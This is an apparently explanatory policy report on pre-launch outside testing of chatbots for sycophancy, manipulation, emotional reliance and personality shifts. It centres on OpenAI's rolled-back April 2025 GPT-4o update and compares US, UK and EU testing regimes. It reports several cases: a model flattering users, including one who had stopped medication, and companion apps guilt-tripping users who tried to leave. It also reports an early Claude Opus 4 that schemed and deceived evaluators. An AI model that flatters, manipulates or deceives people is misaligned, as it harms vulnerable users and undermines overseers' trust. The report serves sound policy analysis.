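# Should outside testers review AI chatbots for sycophancy, manipulation and personality changes before launch?

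## The 2025 ChatGPT update and the harms in question

In April 2025 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, released an update to GPT-4o, the chatbot's default AI model, and withdrew it within days. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with users and flattered them even when this was untruthful or against their interests. OpenAI's own checks before release did not stop the update. Government institutes and independent groups also test some AI models before release, but they look mostly for catastrophic risks, meaning mass casualties or comparable damage, for example from biological weapons or cyberattacks, rather than for problems like sycophancy.

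### From the thumbs-up button to the rollback

Most of what outsiders know about the update comes from OpenAI. The company said in a short first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that too much attention to short-term feedback had left the model "overly supportive but disingenuous". It published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on May 2.

OpenAI changes ChatGPT's behavior by training an existing model further. The model first learns from examples of good answers. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to prompts, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. The choice and weighting of these signals shape how the model behaves. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. It also changed the chatbot's memory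 and added more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI called this an early assessment and published no measurements with it.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users complained almost at once. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential", according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes a more serious case. A user reported having stopped taking medication and hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT answered, "I'm proud of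 you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

Late on Sunday, April 27, OpenAI edited the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before every conversation, to reduce the worst of the sycophancy. On Monday it began a full rollback to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that this earlier version, from March, was itself one of "the last couple of" updates that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had described as too sycophantic.

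### What the four checks showed

OpenAI ran four kinds of check on a new model at the time. The first, offline evaluations, runs the model through fixed sets of test questions on mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. The results generally looked good, including those on behavior. But no evaluation in the launch process tracked sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, and their work had not yet reached the people deciding on launches. (Anthropic, a competitor, had built a sycophancy test in 2022.)

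Safety evaluations, which could block a launch, dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users and high-stakes questions about suicide or health. For the most advanced models, they also covered cyberattacks and biological weapons. OpenAI reports no failure in these evaluations. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the candidates that scored highest on intelligence and safety went on to trials with users. A model could still flatter every user after passing all these tests.

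In the A/B tests, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. The test group liked it, and people using the winning candidate, known inside the company as HH, also returned to ChatGPT more often from day to day. But the tests measured success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI had just used to train the model. If those ratings rewarded flattery in training, they would reward it again in the test. OpenAI's account only partly acknowledges this circularity.

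The only warning came from the spot checks, which OpenAI calls "vibe checks", in which experienced staff talk with the model and judge how it behaves. Some testers said the model "felt" slightly off. The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing and that some testers worried more about the change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that, before the launch, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate the user and to keep the conversation going, and opened a channel on the company's messaging system to discuss sycophancy.

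OpenAI then had to decide whether a few testers' impressions were reason enough to hold back an update that had scored well and pleased trial users. It launched the update, citing those users' reaction, and later described the decision as "the wrong call". The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thought the biggest mistake was letting the automated tests and A/B results overrule the testers. That seems right in hindsight, but the mistake is understandable because OpenAI had measurements that favored launching and no measurement of sycophancy to weigh against them. OpenAI has since changed its launch process.

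### How training on feedback can produce flattery

People rate a model's answers, and some give a higher mark to an answer that agrees with them, or that sounds kind, than to one that corrects them. Training uses the marks but not the reasons for them, so the model becomes more likely to agree with users, even when they are wrong.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains mathematically how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can make a chatbot more sycophantic. Developers usually take people's choices between pairs of answers and fit a reward model to them, a program that predicts which answer people would prefer. If raters tend to prefer answers that share the user's mistake, the reward model scores those answers higher. Training then multiplies each answer's original probability by *e* raised to the power of (*β* × score) and rescales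 the results so that they add up to one. The number *β* sets how strongly training favors high-scoring answers.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a model goes along with a user's error in half of its answers, and the reward model scores those answers half a point higher than the ones that correct the error. The share of agreeing answers rises from 50% to 62% when *β* is 1, and to 88% when *β* is 4. A slight preference among raters can therefore become a strong tendency in the model. But if the original model almost never endorses the error, there is little agreement to amplify.

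To see how often reward models favor agreement, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the questions. When they picked the highest-scoring reply from larger and larger batches, sycophancy became more common on those questions and less common on the rest. The scores favored correcting the user on most of the questions, so feedback can also train a model to correct people.

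Raters may be less fond of flattery than simple accounts suggest. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three datasets in which people chose between answers. In one, which Anthropic had gathered from paid raters, the preferred answer was the more agreeable of the two in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable in 24.9%. In another, Community Alignment, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. The preference for agreement was often strongest when the user was right, in which case agreeing is not a fault.

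The exception matters for ChatGPT, though. When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, the lean toward the more agreeable answer was 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena, a website where ordinary users vote on answers, but slightly negative in Community Alignment. A thumbs-up in ChatGPT looks more like a Chatbot Arena vote, since it comes from a user with a stake in the conversation. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the question also rates the reply. Nobody has publicly tested this on ChatGPT's own data, but feedback on Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, provides a hint. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs or values, or lead the user to act against those values. In user-submitted feedback, these conversations received thumbs-up at a higher-than-average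 rate.

### Four consumer harms

Flattery is one of several consumer harms, meaning psychological, physical or financial harm to a person from ordinary chatbot use.

*Sycophancy* means agreeing with, flattering or validating a user at the expense of truth or of the user's interests. The soggy cereal cafe is a mild example. Because agreement is often deserved, Bhattacharjee and colleagues count only inappropriate agreement, which means they must first establish whether the user's claim holds up. The problem goes beyond one company. Willison (2026) quotes figures from Anthropic, which ran an automatic classifier over conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. The classifier found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

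*Manipulation* means influencing a person's beliefs or choices by means that bypass or impair their own judgment. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), contrasts it with rational persuasion, which offers facts and reasons that the listener can weigh. Some companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance, manipulate users who try to leave, with replies such as "I exist solely for you. Please don't leave." For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) sent 1,200 goodbyes to six popular companion apps, and 37% of the replies used an appeal to guilt, a teasing hook or a similar tactic. In their experiments, such replies increased people's activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times, because of curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment.

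*Emotional reliance* is dependence on a chatbot for comfort or company that harms the user or displaces human contact. An example is a user who stops seeing friends because the chatbot is easier to talk to. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) distinguishes healthy use from exclusive attachment at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations, so liking a chatbot is not enough to count as emotional reliance.

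A *personality shift* is a change between two versions of the same product in the model's character, its stable pattern of tone, values and conduct in conversation. The April update was one, and OpenAI did not announce it in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. Another came in August 2025, when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default. GPT-5 validated users less and handled signs of mental illness better, yet some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. Personality shifts are therefore hard to class as harms, because a company that corrects sycophancy will change a character that some of its users have grown attached to. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o for good in 2026, The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* traced the model's popularity and its danger to the same quality, its humanlike way of building emotional connections.

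### How they differ from catastrophic risks

The most obvious difference between catastrophes and consumer harms is the severity of each case. A catastrophe harms a great many people at once, whereas a consumer harm reaches people one by one and is usually minor, such as an inflated opinion of a business plan. But the worst consumer cases are grave. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. This count does not show how many of them would have fallen ill anyway.

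Everyone who uses a chatbot is exposed to its personality, whereas few people will ever ask one about pathogens. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users when the update went out. Sharma and colleagues studied 1.5 million Claude conversations and found a severe risk of distorting the user's picture of reality in fewer than one in 1,000. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of users in a given week showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users by then, so 0.15% is 1.2 million people. The Claude figure covers conversations that could do harm, and OpenAI's figures cover users who show certain signs, whatever the cause, so none of them measures how many people chatbots have harmed. Akbulut and colleagues raise the possibility that small harms to individuals add up to a large one for society,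 but this has not been shown.

Consumer harms are also easier for a company to undo. OpenAI restored its earlier model in about a day, whereas nobody can recall an engineered virus. The harm to users may last longer, since a person who quit medication because of a chatbot's praise does not get better when the company restores the old model.

The harm from a sycophantic reply also depends on the user. A specialist can judge instructions for making a nerve agent dangerous without knowing who asked, but "You're right, cut them off" might be sound advice for one person and feed another's paranoia. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people prone to delusional thinking, perhaps 5% to 15% of the population, are among the most vulnerable to constant validation. Stored information about the user can also affect how sycophantic a model is. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee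 and colleagues found that placing a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points, so a tester with a blank account may see a less sycophantic chatbot than a regular user does.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) discusses manipulation both as a tool for criminals and extremists and as a way for an AI system to evade human control. OpenAI used to list "mass manipulation" among the risks it assessed before release. It dropped this risk from the list on April 15, 2025, according to Georgetown Law, nine days before the sycophantic update began to go out.

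*Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that at least eight US states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws in October 2026. Iowa's suit alleges that ChatGPT feigns compassion while preying on the vulnerable. OpenAI replied that it has built in protections for children and will keep improving them. Lawsuits come after the harm, and the question here is whether outside testers should check chatbots for sycophancy, manipulation, emotional reliance and personality changes before release. Supporters, including a group of state attorneys general who have written to the companies, say that a company should not be the only judge of a product it is eager to launch. Opponents would let companies do their own testing, but expect them to correct problems quickly and hold them liable for harm. A narrower position would require outside checks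 only for chatbots that children use.

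## Who may test models before release, and for what

Outside testers usually see an unreleased model because its developer lets them. No federal law in the United States and no statute in Britain gives a government institute the right to examine a chatbot before launch, so access depends on what the company and the tester agree to. The European Union has binding rules for AI models but leaves most of the testing to the companies. Nearly all outside testing before release concerns national security or dangers to society at large. A few outside tests have dealt with consumer harms, but no company had to delay a launch until the results were in.

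### The US Commerce Department's agreements

The main US government tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The agreements covered joint safety assessments and research into reducing risks, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. That scope could include almost any kind of test, but the first results, from late 2024, dealt with biology, cyberattacks, software development and the strength of one model's safeguards.

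On May 5, 2026, CAISI also signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the parties had renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Staff from other parts of government can take part, and some testing can happen in classified settings.

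The announcement sets no minimum period of access, doesn't require anyone to publish results and gives no power to delay a launch. NIST expects the testing to inform the government and lead to "voluntary product improvements". A company that got a bad result could therefore launch anyway, though it might hesitate to ignore a warning from the department that is its main contact in Washington.

Developers often give CAISI versions of a model with reduced or no safeguards. This makes sense for national security, because a model that refuses questions about nerve agents may still be able to answer them, and an attacker may find a way around the refusals. The tester therefore wants to know what the model could do without safeguards.

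To test for sycophancy, CAISI would need the finished chatbot shortly before launch. The character that users meet comes from the last stages of training, the system prompt and features such as memory, so a version without safeguards may have a different character from the one released. The test should preferably include a realistic user history, since Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a stored profile can make a model more sycophantic. CAISI can ask for this kind of access under the agreements, but has little reason to, given its stated purpose.

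### Executive Order 14409

President Trump created a second arrangement on June 2, 2026, when he signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Its terms are narrower than news reports suggested when they described it as a request that companies show powerful new models to the government before release.

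Several agencies, including the Treasury and the National Security Agency (NSA), had 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The director of the NSA decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can ask whether a model they are working on qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", selected organizations that receive it early, partly to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. This limited release may come well before the public launch.

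All of this is formally voluntary, and the order states that it can't be read as authorizing mandatory licensing or preclearance. Testers are bound by confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements, so the public may never learn what they found. For consumer harms, the threshold matters most. It counts only hacking skills, so even the most manipulative chatbot on the market might never qualify. If a model did qualify, testers would look for ways it could break into computers.

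An official confirmed on August 3 that the administration had finalized the framework but gave no details, CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House still had not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It remained unpublished on October 13, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed some of what outsiders did not know: which models the framework covers, who may see it, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction could affect Britain's testers.

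Conner also calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system, although the order describes it as voluntary. If companies in practice wait for the government's approval, a bad test result could delay a launch even though no public rule provides for it. Without the framework, it is hard to tell how voluntary the arrangement still is in practice.

Critics of the order mostly want to improve its cyber testing. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch errors. Liu proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluations. These centers have experience with AI and cybersecurity and do not depend on developers for money. This would probably make the process more credible,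 but it would still be about cyberattacks.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

The British government set up its AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in 2023 without a statute, and the institute gets access to unreleased models by agreement with their developers. It tests, among other things, whether models can help with biological and chemical weapons or cyberattacks, and whether they might escape human control. Some of its findings appear in its own reports and others in the developers' documents. The institute does not certify models as safe, and developers decide whether to launch them.

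When the government changed the institute's name from "Safety" to "Security" in February 2025, it said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, including crimes such as fraud. Flattery and emotional reliance are hard to classify as security risks. But the institute's Human Influence team studies how AI affects the people who talk to it. The team has asked whether people want AI systems to behave like humans, whether chatbots inform or mislead voters, and what makes a model persuasive.

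These subjects are close to the consumer harms, but none of the studies the AI Security Institute lists for the team tested an unreleased model. So there is no public evidence that the team has checked a model for sycophancy, manipulation or emotional reliance before launch. It could have done so privately, since the institute does not publish everything it tells developers.

Britain may be closest to this kind of testing, because one institute there already has early access to models and researchers who know how to study a chatbot's influence on its users. Using both for this testing would require new priorities and the companies' consent, but not a new institution.

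### Private evaluators

Companies also invite private groups to test their models. Two of the best known are METR, a non-profit that measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own, and Apollo Research, which looks for models that deceive their developers or work against them. The terms vary by contract. For its 2025 report on GPT-5, METR had access to the model for several weeks before release and could read its reasoning, but OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text before METR published it.

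A private evaluator cannot veto a launch, but a company may act on its advice. In 2025, Apollo tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and advised against releasing it because it schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic responded by training the model further, and it alone decided whether the changes were enough. It then launched a later version and published Apollo's advice in the system card, the report that a company releases with a new model.

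The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, describes its members' practice in *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. Members may bring in third parties to confirm a company's claims, add an independent method or supply expertise it lacks. The report concerns "critical safety capabilities", which in this field usually means biological weapons, cyberattacks and the like, so it leaves little room for ordinary conversation. But all three reasons would apply just as well to sycophancy, and the third perhaps better, since few AI companies are experts in delusions or loneliness.

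AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than 100 researchers and leaders of organizations, asks AI companies to let outside evaluators work inside them with the same access as the senior staff who assess comparable risks. Payment should not depend on the findings. The evaluator should control its own report, and the company should be able to remove only certain sensitive information, within a time limit. METR's GPT-5 report would not have met the condition on control, because OpenAI had to approve it. The signatories want evaluators for "a range of priority risk areas" but do not list them, so a company could meet every condition and still leave out consumer harms.

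One of the early examples the AI Evaluator Forum gives for its standard contract terms concerns a consumer harm. Transluce, a non-profit in San Francisco, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between chatbots and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. It measured dozens of models on 14 kinds of behavior and worked directly with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk, but that most models were still too willing to help with farewell notes and similar tasks, even when the user was clearly in distress. OpenAI welcomed the "encouraging progress", and Anthropic called such reports useful for seeing where its safeguards hold up. Transluce plans to release its tools publicly by the end of 2026. Any company or institute could then run them on a model before launch, but none would be required to.

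Outside tests of sycophancy itself are rarer. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for sycophancy and other problems, with some of the usual filters relaxed. Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* reports that Anthropic's models refused more often and were more cautious, but could still be sycophantic and occasionally confirmed a user's delusions. The models were already public, so this was not pre-release testing. Each company was also testing a competitor, so it knew the technology well but had its own interest in the result.

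OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 comes closer. OpenAI measured sycophancy itself, but an outside team from Microsoft also examined versions of the model before launch for a long list of possible harms, including persuasion, emotional dependency and poor responses to people in crisis. However, Microsoft is a large investor in OpenAI and sells its models, so it would fail the AI Evaluator Forum's test of independence, which excludes evaluators with other significant business with the company.

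In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that includes independent audits. President Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball found no enforcement mechanism in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies have since agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls a month later. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, they have not set a deadline for the auditors to finish.

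The accord's internal controls are meant to monitor a model's "capabilities and alignment" and to keep models from hacking into other systems. Alignment roughly means that a model behaves as its developers and users intend, and a chatbot that flatters people against their interests arguably fails at that. An auditor could argue this and ask to see the company's sycophancy tests, but the company would decide whether to agree.

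### Manipulation under EU law

The EU's AI Act addresses manipulation in a general ban and in its rules for the most capable models. The ban, in Article 5, has applied to AI systems of every size since February 2025. It covers subliminal and "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" techniques that materially distort a person's behavior by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead the person to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, and this must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A companion rule bans systems from exploiting weaknesses that come from age, disability, or social or economic situation.

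Some of this fits chatbots well. Significant harm can be psychological or financial, and the company need not have intended it. The European Commission accepts in its 2025 guidelines that a system can learn manipulative techniques from human feedback without anyone intending it, which is close to how ChatGPT became sycophantic.

The ban's conditions are still hard to meet. When ChatGPT praised a user who reported having stopped taking medication, the possible harm was serious, but the user had already made that decision. A regulator would have to show that the praise led to a further decision, such as staying off the medication. Flattery about the soggy cereal cafe might lead to a decision but probably not to significant harm. A companion app that begs its user not to leave is using a manipulative technique, but another fifteen minutes of chat is a small harm. A personality shift may involve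 no manipulative technique at all. National authorities also enforce the ban against products already in use, and no outsider has to check whether a chatbot complies before launch.

The second set of rules applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable ones. Their developers must evaluate them and reduce the risks. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way to do this. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

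Signatories must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also have qualified independent evaluators test the model, unless it is at least as safe as a comparable model that has already gone through the process, or the company has searched properly and found no qualified evaluator. The company reports to the EU's AI Office, and the public receives a summary at most. If the company finds the risk unacceptable, it should not launch the model. Since August 2026 the Commission has also had the power to evaluate models itself and to have them restricted or withdrawn.

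The code goes further than the American and British arrangements because it includes manipulation among the things outsiders should test for. But it covers a particular kind of manipulation, the strategic distortion of beliefs or behavior, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. Examples would be a model that runs a propaganda campaign or one that talks a minister into a decision.

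An ordinary flattering chatbot has no strategy or target, and it pushes no opinion of its own. In a sense it does the reverse of persuading, since it moves toward the user's view and leaves the user more confident in it. The GPT-4o update reached a large population, but it told each user something different. A flattering model could score low on a test of persuasive power, and the company could truthfully report a low risk of harmful manipulation.

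Emotional reliance and personality shifts are not among the four risks either. The code does direct companies to consider other risks, including risks to public mental health, which is probably the best way to cover consumer harms. But the company makes the first judgment on whether such a risk is systemic, and the Act ties systemic risk to the special capabilities of the most advanced models, which flattery doesn't require. The maker of a small companion app that runs on another company's model would usually have none of these duties, even if its whole business is emotional attachment.

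The code's exception for comparable models could also leave an update like OpenAI's of April 2025 without outside evaluation. OpenAI expected that update to be subtle, and a company with the same expectation might well conclude that the new version was as safe as the old one.

### Three bills in Congress

Legislation could replace the voluntary US arrangements. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals, none of which Congress has passed. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models.

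Three proposals differ in who would test models. Under the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, government evaluators would work inside companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could stop a release. The MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act would leave testing to independent verification organizations, which are private bodies that assess AI systems. Under the MONITOR Act, a company would also need approval before releasing an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards.

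The bills as they stand probably would not cover sycophantic chatbots, judging by the provisions that Hashim and colleagues describe. Those provisions concern dangerous frontier models, human oversight and the pace at which AI improves, and none of them mentions flattery, emotional reliance or personality changes. A regulator with the power to write safety standards might add consumer harms later, depending on how the final law defined danger. The liability rules in SAFE cover unintended actions that a model takes against third parties, but a court probably would not count someone harmed in conversation with a chatbot as a third party, because that person is its user.

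Campaigners for mandatory testing have also treated the two subjects separately. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media, asked the Senate to require independent evaluations of advanced models. They complained that companies had released products that endanger users. But the minimum they proposed was for catastrophic risks, and they mentioned child chatbot safety only among other measures that deserve attention.

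The table sets the arrangements side by side.

| Arrangement | Basis and access | Can a bad result stop a launch? | Harms covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | Voluntary; unreleased models, often with safeguards reduced or removed | No formal power | National security risks |
| Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary; up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Not under the order; practice unclear | Cyberattacks |
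| UK AISI | Voluntary; unreleased models | No | Mainly security risks; Human Influence team lists no pre-release tests |
| Private evaluators | Contract; access varies | Only if the company agrees | Mostly catastrophic risks; a few tests of sycophancy, emotional reliance and mental health crises |
| White House accord | Voluntary; auditors due by December 31, 2026 | No enforcement mechanism | Capabilities, alignment and hacking; consumer harms not specified |
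| EU ban on manipulation | Binding; no testing before launch | No, but authorities can act afterward | Manipulation that causes significant harm |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary way to meet binding duties; independent evaluators, with exceptions | Yes, through the company or the Commission | Four systemic risks, including large-scale or high-stakes manipulation |
| SAFE, MONITOR and FRONTIER | Proposed laws; government or private testers | Yes, if passed | Dangerous frontier models; no consumer harms named |

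## The case for outside review before consumer launches

Most of the pressure to extend outside testing to ordinary conversation has come from US state officials who enforce consumer protection law. On December 9, 2025, attorneys general from 42 states and other jurisdictions wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the makers of companion chatbots such as Replika and Nomi (Attorneys General, 2025). Both Republicans and Democrats signed the letter. Inside Investigator's list of signatories does not include California, where 11 of the 13 companies have their addresses, but California's attorney general had written separately to OpenAI's board.

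### The attorneys general's letter

The attorneys general link sycophantic and "delusional" chatbot answers to the suicides of a 14-year-old and a 16-year-old, a murder-suicide in Connecticut, two other deaths, domestic violence, poisoning and hospitalizations for psychosis. They write that some of the people harmed had no earlier vulnerability. Most of their evidence comes from press reports, and a report that someone talked with a chatbot before a death doesn't establish what caused it.

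They are also alarmed by chatbots' conversations with children. Chatbots with adult personas had pursued romances with children and told them to hide the relationships from their parents. One chatbot told the user of a child's account to stop taking prescribed mental health medication and explained how to hide having stopped. Some of these cases have little to do with flattery, so a test for sycophancy alone would not find them.

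The attorneys general use "delusional" to mean any output that is false or likely to mislead, including a chatbot's claim to be a real person. Read literally, this definition covers every factual error, and no chatbot could pass a test that allowed no errors.

Most of the laws the attorneys general invoke do not mention AI. These laws require companies to warn users of risks, keep defective products off the market, refrain from unfair or deceptive practices and protect children's privacy online. The attorneys general also cite criminal laws against encouraging suicide, bans on giving mental health advice without a license, and Maryland and Vermont statutes on online services for children. General laws had a practical advantage because President Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation in the same week, with an exception for child safety. But the attorneys general say only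 that the companies "may" be breaking these laws, and a court would have to decide whether a flattering answer makes a product defective.

The letter contains 16 demands. Companies should run "reasonable and appropriate safety tests" for harmful sycophantic and delusional outputs, and publish the results, before they release a model to the public. Independent third parties should audit the models, and state and federal regulators should be able to review the audits. Academics and civil society groups should be free to evaluate systems before release and publish their findings without the company's approval. METR needed that approval to publish its report on GPT-5. A company that cannot stem dangerous outputs should recall the product. Companies should also keep safety decisions separate from "revenue optimization".

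These demands leave much to the companies, which would run the required pre-launch tests themselves. The audits have no fixed date, so a company could commission one months after release, and the outsiders with early access could not delay a launch. The attorneys general rely on the threat of a lawsuit to enforce the demands, and they do not say what makes a test reasonable or how bad a result must be to require a recall.

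They asked the companies to commit to the changes by January 16, 2026. No company appears to have published a formal reply by then, though some may have answered privately, since the letter asked for emailed responses and meetings. California Insider's *Tech companies should curb sycophantic and delusional AI outputs, attorneys general say* reports the first reactions. OpenAI said it was reviewing the letter and shared the concerns, and pointed to its work on recognizing distress, but did not address the demand for outside testers. Microsoft declined to comment, and Google and Character Technologies had not responded when the article was published.

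On June 12, 2026, a coalition of 42 attorneys general, led by New York's Letitia James, served OpenAI with a subpoena covering sycophancy and the company's strategies for engaging and retaining users, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI hit with sweeping probe from massive coalition*. OpenAI said it was cooperating, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reported.

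Five of the eight states that sued OpenAI in October had signed the letter. According to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), the states allege that OpenAI misled people into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing. The allegation makes testing a legal issue without a law requiring it. This approach is limited, though, because a company that makes no promises about testing cannot mislead anyone about it.

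### Three other proposals

Much of the letter closely matches a list that three former federal officials had published a month earlier through Georgetown Law (2025). The demand to separate revenue from safety decisions is almost word for word the same. The two documents differ on who should test. The Georgetown list calls for independent audits that government agencies would ideally conduct and could at minimum review. The attorneys general asked only that agencies be able to review the audits, and they added early access for academics.

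Both documents call for a recall if the company cannot fix the product. The former officials also want companies to publish who authorized each release and to stop rewarding executives for sycophantic designs that keep users coming back. They think companies are unlikely to do these things voluntarily because it could cost them revenue. They wrote the list partly for policymakers who might require these steps.

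Common Sense Media, a non-profit that rates media and technology for families, focuses on children. In its *Statement on California Assembly Passage of AB 2023 to Protect Children* (2026), founder James Steyer backs a California bill that requires independent audits of companion chatbots because, he says, companies "cannot be trusted to grade their own homework". He does not say what should happen after a failed audit. But in October 2026, about two months after ChatGPT for Teens launched, the group found faults in some of its protections and called on OpenAI to keep teenagers off the chatbot until they could use it safely, Fortune reports.

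A third proposal is for the government to designate a public or non-profit body to evaluate chatbots that people use for mental health support, including general ones such as ChatGPT. It comes from six researchers and clinicians, most of them at Stanford, the University of Texas at Austin and Carnegie Mellon, in a comment to the Food and Drug Administration published by Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (Stanford HAI, 2025). They cite a survey of 2,000 US adults in which 24% had used language models for mental health purposes, and they know of no public or non-profit body that evaluates chatbots for this use. They point to NIST's face recognition test as an example to follow. Vendors submit their software, and NIST measures its accuracy and demographic bias.

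The evaluator would need access to the version of the chatbot that people use, because researchers usually test a model through its API, a connection for programmers, and the model may behave differently in the app. The authors do not ask for the evaluation before launch, and they set no penalty for a poor score. They also warn that no existing test is good enough to certify a chatbot as a therapist, which is a reason to measure first and leave approval for later.

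### Five premises

These groups share a line of reasoning, although none of them sets it out in full:

1. Users reward flattery, so the figures by which a company judges its chatbot favor flattery as well.
2. Users cannot easily see when flattery harms them.
3. A single update reaches hundreds of millions of people at once.
4. A company corrects a fault only after people have met it.
5. A tester with no stake in how much people use the chatbot would weigh the evidence differently.

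If all this is true, someone outside the company should examine a chatbot before launch.

The claim about companies' figures fits the April 2025 update, since the trial users preferred the flattering version and came back to it more often. It also fits what happened after OpenAI released the less flattering GPT-5. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users. He declared a "Code Orange" over competition and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. A company under that pressure has a reason to make its chatbot a little warmer again.

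Still, OpenAI released GPT-5, and it withdrew the April update when its most vocal users hated it. Flattery can embarrass a company as well as make it money. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025) asks whether companies have run A/B tests to measure how sycophancy affects retention and paid accounts. No company seems to have answered publicly, though the June subpoena may produce an answer. The incentive is easiest to see in companion apps. In experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, guilt-tripping replies to a goodbye kept people chatting.

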